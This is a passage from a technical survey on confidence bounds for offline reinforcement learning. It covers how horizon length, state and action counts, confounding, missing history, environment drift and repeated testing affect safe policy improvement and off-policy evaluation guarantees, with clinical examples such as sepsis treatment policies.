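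The threshold for "small enough" originally shrank only with the fourth root of the number of transitions. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-Policy Evaluation*, improved this to the square root. Their proof also allows transitions to depend on earlier ones in any way, as long as each reward and next state follow the environment's fixed probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1, a kernel of at most 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 transitions, the improvement lowers the threshold from about 10.5 to 0.86.

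The interval involves no product of ratios, so it avoids the curse of horizon, but its width still depends on the horizon. In the 2021 form, the weights on the recorded rewards have to average about 1/(1 − γ), or 100, and the threshold multiplies their size. The value can lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the candidates include constant functions over that full range and both ends use the same weights, the interval reaches at least 86 on either side of the estimate, which makes it close to vacuous.

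This calculation assumes that a single step can change the expected return by as much as 100. If the evaluator knew that one step could change it by at most 2, the same formula would give a half-width of about 1.7. Feng and colleagues report tight intervals on standard benchmarks. The method works best on tasks in which no single step is decisive, but a safety case usually concerns the step at which something goes badly wrong.

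### A lower bound for linear value functions

When there are very many states, evaluators often assume that value is a linear function of a few known features. In 2020 Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved that the number of records needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon under this assumption. Even if the value function of every policy is exactly linear in d features and the logs cover every direction in the feature space, any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy, where H is the horizon.

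With eight features, the construction works roughly as follows. Each step has four states that appear in the logs, all with the same value v, and a fifth that never does. The fifth state's feature vector is half the sum of the other four, so by linearity its value is 2v. The evaluation policy always moves to the next step's fifth state, so the recorded states one step earlier also have value 2v, and the value doubles with every step back from the end. If the value reaches 1 after 20 doublings, the average reward at the last step is about one millionth. Distinguishing that from zero in noisy rewards takes about 4²⁰, or 10¹², records.

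The logs cover the features but not the states that the policy visits, and extrapolating to those states doubles any error at each step. The Bellman intervals would remain valid but would also be wide, because no moderate weights on the recorded transitions could reproduce the policy's visits.

Wang, Foster and Kakade name two ways to avoid loose bounds over long horizons. The logs can resemble the data that the evaluation policy would produce, or the features can satisfy much stronger conditions than representing the true values. In their proof for the bootstrap, Hao and colleagues place a condition of the second type on the regression.

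### How much of SPIBB's sample requirement comes from its proof

The horizon enters SPIBB's formula through the factor V²/(1 − γ)², where V is the largest absolute return. Increasing γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 20 steps to 100. If V stays the same, the required number of records per state-action pair rises 25-fold. In Wienhöft and colleagues' example with 100 states, it rises from about 100 million to 2.5 billion.

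If the limit applies to each reward instead of the return, V also becomes five times as large. The requirement then rises 625-fold, to over 60 billion. Part of that increase is only an effect of scale, because a permitted loss of 0.1 is a smaller share of a larger range. If the permitted loss grows in proportion to V, the requirement again rises 25-fold.

Part of this factor comes from the proof. In 2013 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues studied an evaluator who can sample any state-action pair. With rewards of at most 1, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair, up to logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. If the range of returns is instead fixed at V, the number becomes V²/((1 − γ)ε²), which rises only fivefold when γ goes from 0.95 to 0.99.

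At γ = 0.95, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, that expression equals 2,000. SPIBB's requirement of 100 million is 2,000 multiplied by 20 for the extra horizon factor, 32 for the constant and 78 for the logarithm. The comparison is rough, because a fixed dataset does not allow sampling at will and the 2,000 omits its own constant and logarithm. Still, it suggests that most of the 100 million comes from the method of proof.

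The extra factor of 20 comes from bounding the L1 error of each next-state distribution and then assuming that these errors all lower the policy's value as much as possible. Lobel and Parr showed that no general argument using only the L1 error can do much better. A sharper proof bounds the error in the expected value of the next state, and this error is small when the possible next states have similar values.

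### When the horizon enters only through a logarithm

For episodes of H steps with rewards of at most 1 per step, Steier's survey gives the best possible rate for learning a policy within ε of optimal as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. Scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 removes H² and leaves SAH/ε². The remaining H arises because the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, so the learner has to estimate H separate models, and each episode contributes only one transition to each.

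If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, all H transitions in an episode help estimate a single model. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must still grow polynomially with the horizon, even when the total reward is at most 1. Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues refuted this in 2020 with an algorithm for which that number grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

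That algorithm chooses its own actions as it learns, but in 2021 Tongzheng Ren and colleagues proved a similar result for fixed logs. If there are K episodes, the total reward in each is at most 1, and each state-action pair is visited with probability at least d_m, then the error in a policy's estimated value is of order 1/√(K × d_m), up to logarithms. But d_m can shrink as the horizon grows. In the task where one wrong action ruins the episode, d_m halves with every added step if progress is recorded as a separate state for each step.

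The more recent *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves high-probability error bounds that shrink as either the number of trajectories or their length grows. This length is that of the recorded trajectories, not the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). A few very long records can therefore replace many short ones, which would suit a hospital with one cart that has run for years. The state may have far more variables than there are trajectories or time points, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. The bounds assume that the value of each action is a sum of smooth functions of single variables, only a few of which matter.

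### Which dependence is removable

With returns between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy depends on the horizon as follows.

| What the evaluator can assume | Growth with the horizon | Can a better method reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can run the policy itself | None | Not needed |
| Known action probabilities, but histories may never lead to the same state | Exponential | No |
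| Observed Markov states that the logs cover, continuous actions | Linear | Xie and colleagues conjecture not |
| The same, with finitely many actions and one fixed policy | None in the main error term | Not needed |
| Finitely many states and actions, learning a near-optimal policy, probabilities that differ by step | Linear | No |
| The same, with unchanging probabilities | Logarithmic | Little left to gain |
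| Values linear in known features, logs that cover only the features | Exponential | No |

(Visit ratios and minimum visit probabilities stay fixed as the horizon grows, where they apply.)

An evaluator can therefore avoid the exponential growth only by observing a Markov state and having logs that contain the states the new policy would reach. Better proofs can remove most of the polynomial growth, but so far they have done so mainly in rates with unknown constants, not in bounds that an evaluator can compute. For a 20-step policy that departs substantially from the baseline, the useful check is to count the logged episodes that reach the states the policy would occupy near the end. If almost none do, only new data from a policy closer to the new one will help.

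## What many states and many actions cost

SPIBB's formula requires about 100 million records of each state-action pair in a problem with 100 states and four actions. Larger problems need more data for three separate reasons, and a method that removes one can leave the others in place. Making a bound hold for every pair at once adds only a term logarithmic in the number of pairs. Bounding the L1 error of a whole successor distribution adds a term proportional to the number of possible successors. Recording every pair often enough takes an amount of data proportional to the number of pairs. Researchers often attribute the total to the size of the problem as a whole. *Deep SPI* (2025), for example, calls the required number "gigantic" and linear in the state-action space.

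### Where the hundred million records come from

In this example the formula multiplies 1.28 million by ln(2SA × 2ˢ/δ), with S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and δ = 0.1. The logarithm is the sum of three terms: ln(2/δ) = 3.0 from the failure probability, ln(SA) = 6.0 from the union bound over 400 state-action pairs, and 69.3 from the factor 2ˢ. That factor comes from Weissman's inequality, applied as if every action could lead to every state.

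| States | Union bound over pairs | Whole successor distributions | Original formula, total | Two-successor formula, total | Two-successor formula, all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 million | 8.9 million | 17 million | 15 million | 0.6 billion |
| 100 | 7.7 million | 89 million | 100 million | 21 million | 8.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 887 million | 902 million | 27 million | 107 billion |
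| 10,000 | 14 million | 8.9 billion | 8.9 billion | 33 million | 1.3 trillion |

(Records per pair, except in the last column. Calculated from Wienhöft and colleagues' formulas for four actions, γ = 0.95, returns between −1 and 1, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1.)

Going from 100 states to 10,000 multiplies the number of samples needed per state-action pair by less than 2 for the union bound over pairs, but by 100 for the successor distributions. The last column is calculated for a log that contains every pair equally often, which is never true of real logs.

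### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no questions

The two-successor formula in the table is the main result of Wienhöft and colleagues. They restate each step as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a log contains 1,000 records of an action, which led 400 times to state w, 300 times to x, 200 times to y and 100 times to z. The first question is whether the action led to w, and the answer is yes in 400 of the 1,000 records. The second is whether it led to x, and the answer is yes in 300 of the remaining 600. The third is whether it led to y, and the answer is yes in 200 of the last 300. The other 100 led to z. Multiplying the proportions of "no" answers gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.1 for z, which matches the 100 in 1,000 records.

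In the restated model, each question after the first is an extra state with one available action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The extra states exist only in the proof, so SPIBB runs as before.

With two successors per state-action pair, the factor 2ˢ shrinks to 4, but the number of pairs grows to at most S²A². The logarithm falls from 78.3 to ln(8S²A²/δ) = 16.4, which reduces the number of records required per pair from 100 million to 21 million.

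The original formula is better when 2ˢ is less than 4SA, that is, with few states and many actions. With four actions it is better for up to six states, and with 100 actions for up to twelve. A list of possible successors, like the one Baheri and Wei ask an engineer for, can reduce the requirement as much as the restatement does. If no action can lead to more than four states, 2ˢ in the original formula becomes 2⁴, and the requirement is about 15 million.

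A second version of the result replaces Weissman's inequality with quantiles of a beta distribution and needs about 16 million records. Its derivation assumes that every unknown probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, avoid such assumptions because they see no way to justify them for systems in general. With millions of records, the assumption hardly matters, since Clopper and Pearson's method gives almost the same interval without it.

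Since even these numbers are infeasible, Wienhöft and colleagues treated N as a hyperparameter in their experiments. They computed the bound on loss that the original theorem gives for a chosen N, then used the smaller N at which their own theorems give the same bound. On the 25-state grid, the beta version needed about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB to start beating the baseline.

### Bounding a value instead of a distribution

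The two-successor formula requires 21 million records rather than 100 million because, as in the sharper proofs for long horizons, only the expected value of the next state matters, and many small errors cancel in that expectation. 21 million records still determine the successor distribution less accurately than 100 million would. With 100 equally likely successors and N records, the L1 error is typically about 8/√N, which is more than the 5.7/√N that the formula uses in place of the L1 radius.

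If the value function is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of this expectation directly, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of successors. For 400 pairs, δ = 0.1 and values between −1 and 1, the margin is about 4.2/√N, compared with 12.5/√N using the L1 distance.

The difficulty is that the value function normally comes from the same data, so it may fit their accidents. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) deals with this by drawing up a list of candidate value functions for each pair, one of which must lie extremely close to the estimated one. The list has at most Sn/(1 − γ) entries for n records in total, so a union bound over it again costs only a logarithm. The resulting inequality applies to every pair with at least

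1 + 8 × ln( 6S²An / ((1 − γ)δ) )

records. For 100 states, four actions, a million records, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, that is about 250 records, and for 10,000 states it is about 330. (This is where the inequality starts to apply. High accuracy takes more.)

A full model of an environment with S states and A actions has about S²A transition probabilities. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains that offline learning can succeed with far fewer records than that, even though the model is then badly estimated. In the worst case, the number of records any method needs still grows with the number of states, multiplied by a factor for how poorly the logs cover the target policy.

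### Changing the policy only where data are dense

That worst case assumes a policy that may differ from the baseline in any state. SPIBB changes the baseline only at well-recorded state-action pairs, but its bound still depends on the total number of pairs in the environment. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) introduces Decision Points RL, whose bound counts only the pairs that appear at least N times in the log.

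In each state the method looks for actions with at least N records whose average recorded return is no lower than the baseline's average from that state. A state with such an action is a decision point. Everywhere else the new policy defers to the baseline, for example to the doctor on duty, so the algorithm needs no formula for what the baseline does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss against the baseline is at most

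(V/(1 − γ)) × √( (1/N) × ln(C/δ) ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N records and V is the largest possible value when rewards are never negative. C can never exceed the total number of records divided by N. A log of a million steps contains at most 20,000 pairs with 50 records each, however many states there are.

In the example with 100 states, returns from −1 to 1 are shifted to run from 0 to 2, so V = 2. The formula then requires about 1.3 million records per pair if C is 400 and about 850,000 if C is 20. Counting fewer pairs reduces the number of records by only about a third. Most of the improvement on 21 million comes from a smaller constant, because the proof is based on comparing averages of recorded returns instead of chaining estimates of single steps.

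C is a problem because an ordinary union bound requires a list of statements that does not depend on the outcomes in the data, but here the same log supplies both the list and the averages. Using separate parts of the log for the list and the averages would avoid this.

Using recorded returns also helps when an action is common but leads to many different states. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test problems, a good action leads into a "forest" of states, each of which appears only rarely in the log. A method that penalises rare states avoids this action, but Decision Points RL takes it because the log contains many returns that followed it, regardless of which forest states were visited.

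### What exact intervals and known structure save

Statistical model checkers estimate transition probabilities by simulation, and they also need more samples when a model has many states and actions. The standard method divides δ equally among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much each of several improvements reduces the number of samples needed to estimate every probability in a model to a given precision. For each improvement, they divided the standard method's sample count by the improved method's.

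| Improvement | Average saving factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson intervals instead of Hoeffding's inequality | 1.28 | 1.20–1.44 |
| One estimate instead of two for pairs with two successors | 1.05 | 1.00–1.09 |
| Multiplying probabilities instead of adding them in a union bound | 1.01 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Merging chains of steps | 1.23 | 1.00–2.01 |
| All of these and other knowledge of the model, with Wilson intervals | 1.75 | 1.22–3.09 |

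Exact intervals save few samples here because the sample size has to be large enough for a probability of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is tightest. They save far more when the probability is near 0 or 1, as the rule of three shows. Replacing the union bound saves only 1% of the samples. Estimates for different pairs are independent, so the probability that all of them are right is the product of their individual probabilities, and an evaluator can give each pair a slightly larger share of δ than the union bound allows.

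The evaluator can get by with even less data when it wants to answer one question rather than learn the whole model. If the graph of possible transitions is known, it shows which states are certain to reach the goal and which can never reach it, whatever the probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate anything in those states. In some regions, a policy can get from any state to any other with certainty if it keeps trying. All the states in such a region have the same value, so the evaluator only needs to consider the ways out of it.

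On nine questions, these ideas reduced the samples needed for a given precision by factors of 2 to 134, and by more than 10 in six cases. For a protocol that lets devices choose network addresses, 455 samples were enough instead of 61,140, and the interval was about 0.04 wide. In one wireless-network model, the number of samples fell from 2.5 million to 179,000, but the interval for the probability was 0.91 wide, which is too wide to be useful.

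These combined figures rely on Wilson intervals with a correction meant to guarantee their coverage. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with *What Are the Odds?*, reports that coverage still falls slightly short at high confidence levels when the probability is near 0 or 1. Dividing δ among thousands of transitions requires such high confidence levels. Clopper and Pearson's intervals are safer, and on their own they saved almost the same amount.

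Structure shared between pairs can also reduce the number of records needed. On a slippery floor, for example, the probability of slipping may be the same in every cell and direction. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) lets the user declare which pairs share the same unknown probabilities, then pools their records. If all 400 pairs in the earlier example shared the same probabilities, the 21 million records needed for each pair could come from any of them, and the total would fall from 8.4 billion to 21 million.

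Pruning requires no data and removes actions that no optimal policy could need. It removes an action if the action's best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome. In experiments with 1,024 data sets of each size, pooling and pruning each reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some benchmarks.

Pooling lets one wrong estimate affect many state-action pairs at once. In the worst runs on three benchmarks, policies fell further below the baseline with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that these losses stayed within the permitted loss, but with N = 200 the permitted loss was about 2,895 on a taxi task and 41 on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Raising N to 1,000 reduced the losses in the bad runs and lowered the permitted loss in the game to 19.

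If the baseline policy is unsafe, SPIBB would copy its dangerous actions. A more recent method uses the transition graph to protect against this. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) put a Hoeffding interval around the probability of every transition the graph allows, dividing δ among those transitions only. They then add a shield, which forbids actions whose worst-case chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state is too low. On four benchmarks, the shield usually improved both the average policy and the worst ones, most clearly when there was little data.

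Intervals for single transitions avoid the factor 2ˢ, but combining them gives a looser bound when an action has many successors. The worst plausible model can lower the probabilities of half the successors and raise the others, each by a full margin. The method therefore works best when each action has few possible outcomes. Galesloot and colleagues still describe the counts needed for a tight guarantee of improvement as "prohibitively large".

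### When there are too many pairs to count

With continuous states, a log almost never contains the same state twice. Each state-action pair therefore has at most one record, and a rule based on counts would copy the baseline everywhere. Images cause the same problem, even though the number of possible images is finite. Computing a bound then requires assuming that records of similar situations are informative about one another.

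The simplest assumption is that nearby states have similar values. The continuous version of Decision Points RL counts the records of an action within a distance r of the current state. Its bound on the loss is

(V/(1 − γ)) × √( ln(M/δ) / (2N) ) + 3e,

where M is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-recorded region, and e is the most that an action's value can differ between points in one ball. M is an example of a covering number, which replaces the number of pairs. With six state variables and ten intervals for each, there are a million cells. The logarithm of a million is only 13.8, but 50 records in every cell would take 50 million records. Larger balls need fewer records and increase e, which the user has to assume.

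Sharma and colleagues applied this version to hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with N = 50. The policy deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, so doctors would have few recommendations to review. Only this method, of those tested, produced a policy with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own. But the guarantee did not support this conclusion. With 50 records and δ = 0.05, the square root is at least 0.17 even if M is 1, so the permitted loss exceeds the largest possible value for any γ above about 0.83.

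Another approach is to choose a set F of candidate value functions and a set Π of candidate policies, and to count these candidates instead of states and actions. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that contains ln(|F| × |Π|/δ) and doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states or actions. The logarithm roughly measures how much information it takes to specify a candidate. A linear function of ten features with 16-bit coefficients takes 160 bits, so ln|F| is about 111. A table with a separate 16-bit value for each of 400 state-action pairs takes 6,400 bits, so ln|F| is about 4,400. Because ln|F| grows in proportion to the number of pairs for a table, the bound still loosens as pairs are added when the candidates have no structure.

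The bound needs strong assumptions. Applying one step of the Bellman equation to any candidate in F must give something close to another candidate in F, and any gap between the two increases the error. The method ignores state-action pairs whose density in the data is below a threshold b, and the error grows with U/b, where U is the highest density that any policy could produce. The error also grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 8,000 at γ = 0.95. For the linear functions above, with a policy set of the same size, values up to 1 and U/b = 10, reducing the error to 0.1 would take on the order of 10¹⁴ records, ignoring an unspecified constant.

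The algorithm performed much better than its bound guaranteed. On a pole-balancing task divided into 10,000 states, it learned good policies from 10,000 transitions, an average of one per state. But Liu and colleagues warn that no offline learning method yet gives a sharp confidence interval for how well the learned policy will perform.

Steier's survey lists other quantities that can replace SA, the number of state-action pairs. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, a learner that collects its own data needs on the order of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, whereas a tabular learner needs SAH³/ε². With ten features and 20 steps, the linear rate requires fewer episodes once there are more than about 20,000 pairs, if constants and logarithmic factors are similar. Other rates depend on the rank of the transition model, which is low when a few hidden factors determine what happens next.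 Features from an arbitrary neural network may not satisfy the linear assumption, and the survey warns that applying the linear rate to them can produce misleading confidence. It suggests fitting value functions on part of the data and using the rest to check whether violations of the Bellman equation grow with the horizon.

*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) considers processes that repeat a cycle of stages and gives each stage its own set of functions. A single parameter for each stage controls both the set's covering number and how well its functions can approximate the truth, so simpler stages can use smaller sets.

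Large action sets are a further problem because many algorithms with guarantees adjust the probability of every action separately in every state, which is impossible when the action is a drug dose or a steering angle. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) extends such guarantees to policies defined by a set of parameters, as most policies are in practice. The main difficulty is that states share parameters, so an adjustment that suits one state also changes the policy in others.

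An evaluator with a few finished policies can avoid all these assumptions by counting policies instead of state-action pairs. Budde and colleagues do this for systems too large to store. They simulate whole runs, keep only the outcome of each, and compute an exact binomial interval. This takes constant memory, whereas the memory for a learned model can grow with the square of the number of states. Many of the existing tools they surveyed either produced intervals that missed the true value more often than stated or used more runs than necessary.

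With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, simultaneously bounding the values of 20 policies to within 0.10 takes about 300 runs of each policy, 6,000 in total. The number of runs is the same whether the policies choose among four actions or from a continuous range of doses, but the runs require a faithful simulator or permission to run all 20 policies.

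## Whether the assumptions behind the bounds hold in use

The failure probability δ covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. If an assumption behind the theorem is false, the bound can be wrong far more often than δ allows, and more data may only tighten it around the wrong value. Many of the clearest cases come from medicine, where researchers try to learn treatment policies from hospital records kept for other purposes.

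### Unknown behaviour probabilities

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the "AI Clinician", a policy for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Every four hours, the policy recommends one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers grouped the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions into 750 states. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

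The AI policy was evaluated with weighted importance sampling and a bootstrap. On a separate database of 79,073 admissions, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore the mild discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, compared with the 16.4% of patients in that database who died in hospital.

Importance weights require the probability that the doctors would choose each recorded dose, and nobody knows those probabilities. Komorowski and colleagues estimated them from the records, so the estimates depended on how they grouped patients into states. When they kept the AI policy fixed and tried 500 groupings, its 95% lower bound exceeded the doctors' 95% upper bound in only 66.4% of them. In the other third, the bounds no longer showed the claimed advantage because of a modelling choice that δ doesn't cover. Errors in the probabilities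 also multiply across steps. If the estimates for one patient are 10% too low at each of 18 steps, that patient's weight is 6.7 times too large.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper, warns about such evaluations. It describes a similar policy learned from one of the same databases. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy would have chosen, so all the others had a weight of zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

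Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by letting the policy depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. If the 1% is shared equally among the other 24 actions, a single disagreement between the clinician and the recommendation divides the numerator of a patient's weight by about 2,400.

When software makes the decisions, logging its action probabilities removes the need to estimate them. For human decisions, Gottesman and colleagues recommend inspecting the importance weights and evaluating only policies that resemble the doctors' own. Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need behaviour probabilities, but, like importance weighting, it assumes that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

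### Causes missing from the records

A confounder is a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, one of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. That estimate counted only patients whom doctors had left untreated, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

The same problem weakens another piece of evidence for the AI Clinician, which is that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their own learned policy, but also for random treatment and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero compared with the largest doses given.

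Hidden causes can bias an estimate more when there are many decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example that can be put in medical terms. Suppose half of all patients will survive regardless of treatment, and doctors have a hunch about which ones but never write it down. At each decision they give a drug to 59% of the future survivors and 41% of the others. The drug has no effect, so always giving it would lead to 50% survival. But among patients who received it at all ten decisions, 97% survive, and the importance-weighted estimate for always giving the drug converges to that figure as the amount of data grows.

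No statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder. Namkoong and colleagues ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Their parameter Γ, which is 2 in the drug example, limits how much the factor can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another. If only one decision is confounded and we know which one, a simple lower bound divides every positive weighted return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. They also derive a tighter bound, using the fact that the hidden factor cannot make every outcome worse at once.

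Namkoong and colleagues tested a simple bound and a tighter one on simulated sepsis patients, with a hidden factor that changed the odds of receiving antibiotics on arrival fivefold. Both bounds depend on Γ, the most that the hidden factor is assumed to multiply or divide those odds. With the tighter bound, they could still show that giving antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, but with the simple bound only up to 1.75. Someone who knows how the doctors made the decision has to supply Γ. If hidden factors can affect every decision, Namkoong and colleagues consider the evaluation almost always unreliable.

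*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with a sepsis simulator, in which researchers hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Weighted importance sampling and a fitted model both overestimated the value of the learned policy, which performed poorly when the researchers ran it. End-of-life care also causes confounding, because doctors stop treatment for reasons other than survival. Komorowski and colleagues used a rule to identify and exclude patients receiving such care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that a standard error measure fails to detect the fault this confounding causes in a learned policy.

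Even a recorded factor can distort the result if the evaluation adjusts for it badly. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used fitted Q-evaluation to compare a learned policy with doctors' prescriptions of clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients. With one version of the reward, the policy appeared better by 0.0101 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, with a p-value of 0.0002. A standard sensitivity check suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could account for this difference.

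Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome a prediction based on facts known before treatment. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant, but the new reward also omitted separate terms for death and good recovery, so the subtraction may not explain the whole drop. A comparison of one-year outcomes is more convincing because the final rewards differed only in whether Rhee subtracted the average outcome of all patients or each patient's own predicted outcome. The advantage fell from 0.0133 with the average to −0.0004 with the individual predictions. A prediction made before treatment is the same under every policy, so subtracting it can't change the true difference between two policies. The drop therefore suggests errors in learning or evaluation. Other evaluators can check for such errors by comparing results under the two subtractions, although matching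 results could still share an error.

### States that leave out relevant history

The model-based bounds assume that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. If congestion in the hospital corridor tends to last, a cart that has already waited twice is less likely to get through soon than one that has just arrived, but a model whose state records only "busy" assigns both the same probabilities.

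Baheri and Wei use a likelihood-ratio test to check the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For each state-action pair, they fit a single distribution to all the recorded next states, then fit a separate distribution for each preceding state. If the separate distributions fit much better than chance would explain, the state omits something relevant.

The test found no violation in any of the 160 grid pairs with enough data, or in 15 pairs from a simulated file system in which an AI agent reads, changes and deletes files. When Baheri and Wei removed the record of whether the agent had obtained confirmation for a change from the state, 4 of 7 pairs failed the test.

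Passing the test doesn't establish that the assumption holds, because it covers only pairs with enough records and can miss dependence on anything before the preceding state. Including more history in the test quickly leaves too few records for each pair. When Baheri and Wei also separated the visits by the preceding action, the number of failures in the defective file system fell from 4 to 2, and no pair on the grid had enough records to test. An engineer who adds facts to the state after a failed test should compute the certificate from a separate log, because the first log influenced the choice of state.

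An evaluator who suspects that transitions still depend on history can add η to every radius, where η is the largest L1 distance between the successor distributions that different histories produce for the same state and action. This keeps the certificate valid and raises it by at most Tη/2 over T steps, because each step can move at most η/2 more probability towards harm.

This added term can easily make a certificate vacuous. The largest distance that Baheri and Wei measured on the grid was 0.14, which is within the range expected by chance. Using it as η would add up to 16 × 0.14/2, or 1.1, to a probability. Recomputing the certificate with the larger radii raises it much less. Adding 0.17 to the radius has about the same effect as keeping only a quarter of the log. With a quarter of the log, one fixed shield had a certificate of 0.189, which is above the limit of 0.10 but still informative.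 The evaluator also has to justify η, because the measured distance covers only the histories that the test compared.

Preparing the data can also remove relevant history. Many medical studies, including the AI Clinician's, divide irregular records into fixed time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested this practice on simulated patients. Policies trained on the resampled data looked beneficial when evaluated on the same data but were harmful when run in the simulator. The paper recommends keeping the natural intervals between decisions and using a model that accounts for their length.

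### Environments that change after the data were gathered

A bound applies to the environment that produced the data. Suppose the hospital certified its cautious cart using records from when the corridor was busy half the time. If a new clinic opens and the corridor becomes busy 80% of the time, the cart's value falls from 0.875 to 0.49. Records from before the clinic opened could not have shown this drop, even if they covered a million episodes.

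The AI Clinician learned from admissions between 2001 and 2012. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that changes in medical practice can make sepsis tools less accurate. Rhee's registry covered 129,033 patients, but the main analysis used only those admitted after a 2018 change in treatment guidelines. Keeping about a third of the records widens a Hoeffding margin by a factor of 1.7 and does not protect against later changes in practice.

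The allowance for missing history also works for drift. If no successor distribution moves by more than η in L1 distance after logging ends, adding η to each radius keeps the certificate valid. Old data can't show how large η should be, so someone has to assume a limit and check it against new records once the policy is running.

Deployment can change the environment. People might step aside for one experimental cart but not for twenty. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that respond to the agent's identity. Their certificate still covers a new AI model behind the same shield, but only if the environment, interface, permissions, state description and definition of harm stay the same.

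### Choosing the best result and looking repeatedly

Suppose the hospital accepts a cart if it completes 59 episodes without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on its failure rate. A cart whose true rate is just above 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the hospital tests 20 such carts, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes and can be picked. Each bound is valid on its own, but the hospital uses only the most favourable one.

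Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound. They report that this bound consistently exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy once they had built enough candidates. But the highest of 500 such bounds can't be read as a 95% bound. Their test on a second database avoids this particular problem.

Rechecking the bound as data accumulate causes a similar error. Suppose a cart's true failure rate is just above 5%, and the hospital recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound after every episode and accepts the cart as soon as the bound is at most 5%. The cart passes if it has no failures by episode 59, at most one by episode 93, two by episode 124, three by episode 153, or four by episode 181. The chance that it passes at one of these points is 11.7%, more than twice the stated 5% error rate, and it keeps growing if the hospital continues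 checking.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most of the earlier tools they reviewed gathered samples, computed an interval and gathered more if it was too wide, but mistakenly used the full error probability δ for every interval. They show that for the usual intervals, whose width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a stopping rule can produce, with probability one, an interval that excludes the true value.

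The held-out test of Thomas and colleagues, also called sample splitting, fixes the selection problem. But when the effects are small compared with the noise, the policy that looked best in the first part of the data often fails in the second. Correcting for every candidate uses all the data but allocates part of δ to policies that nobody would choose.

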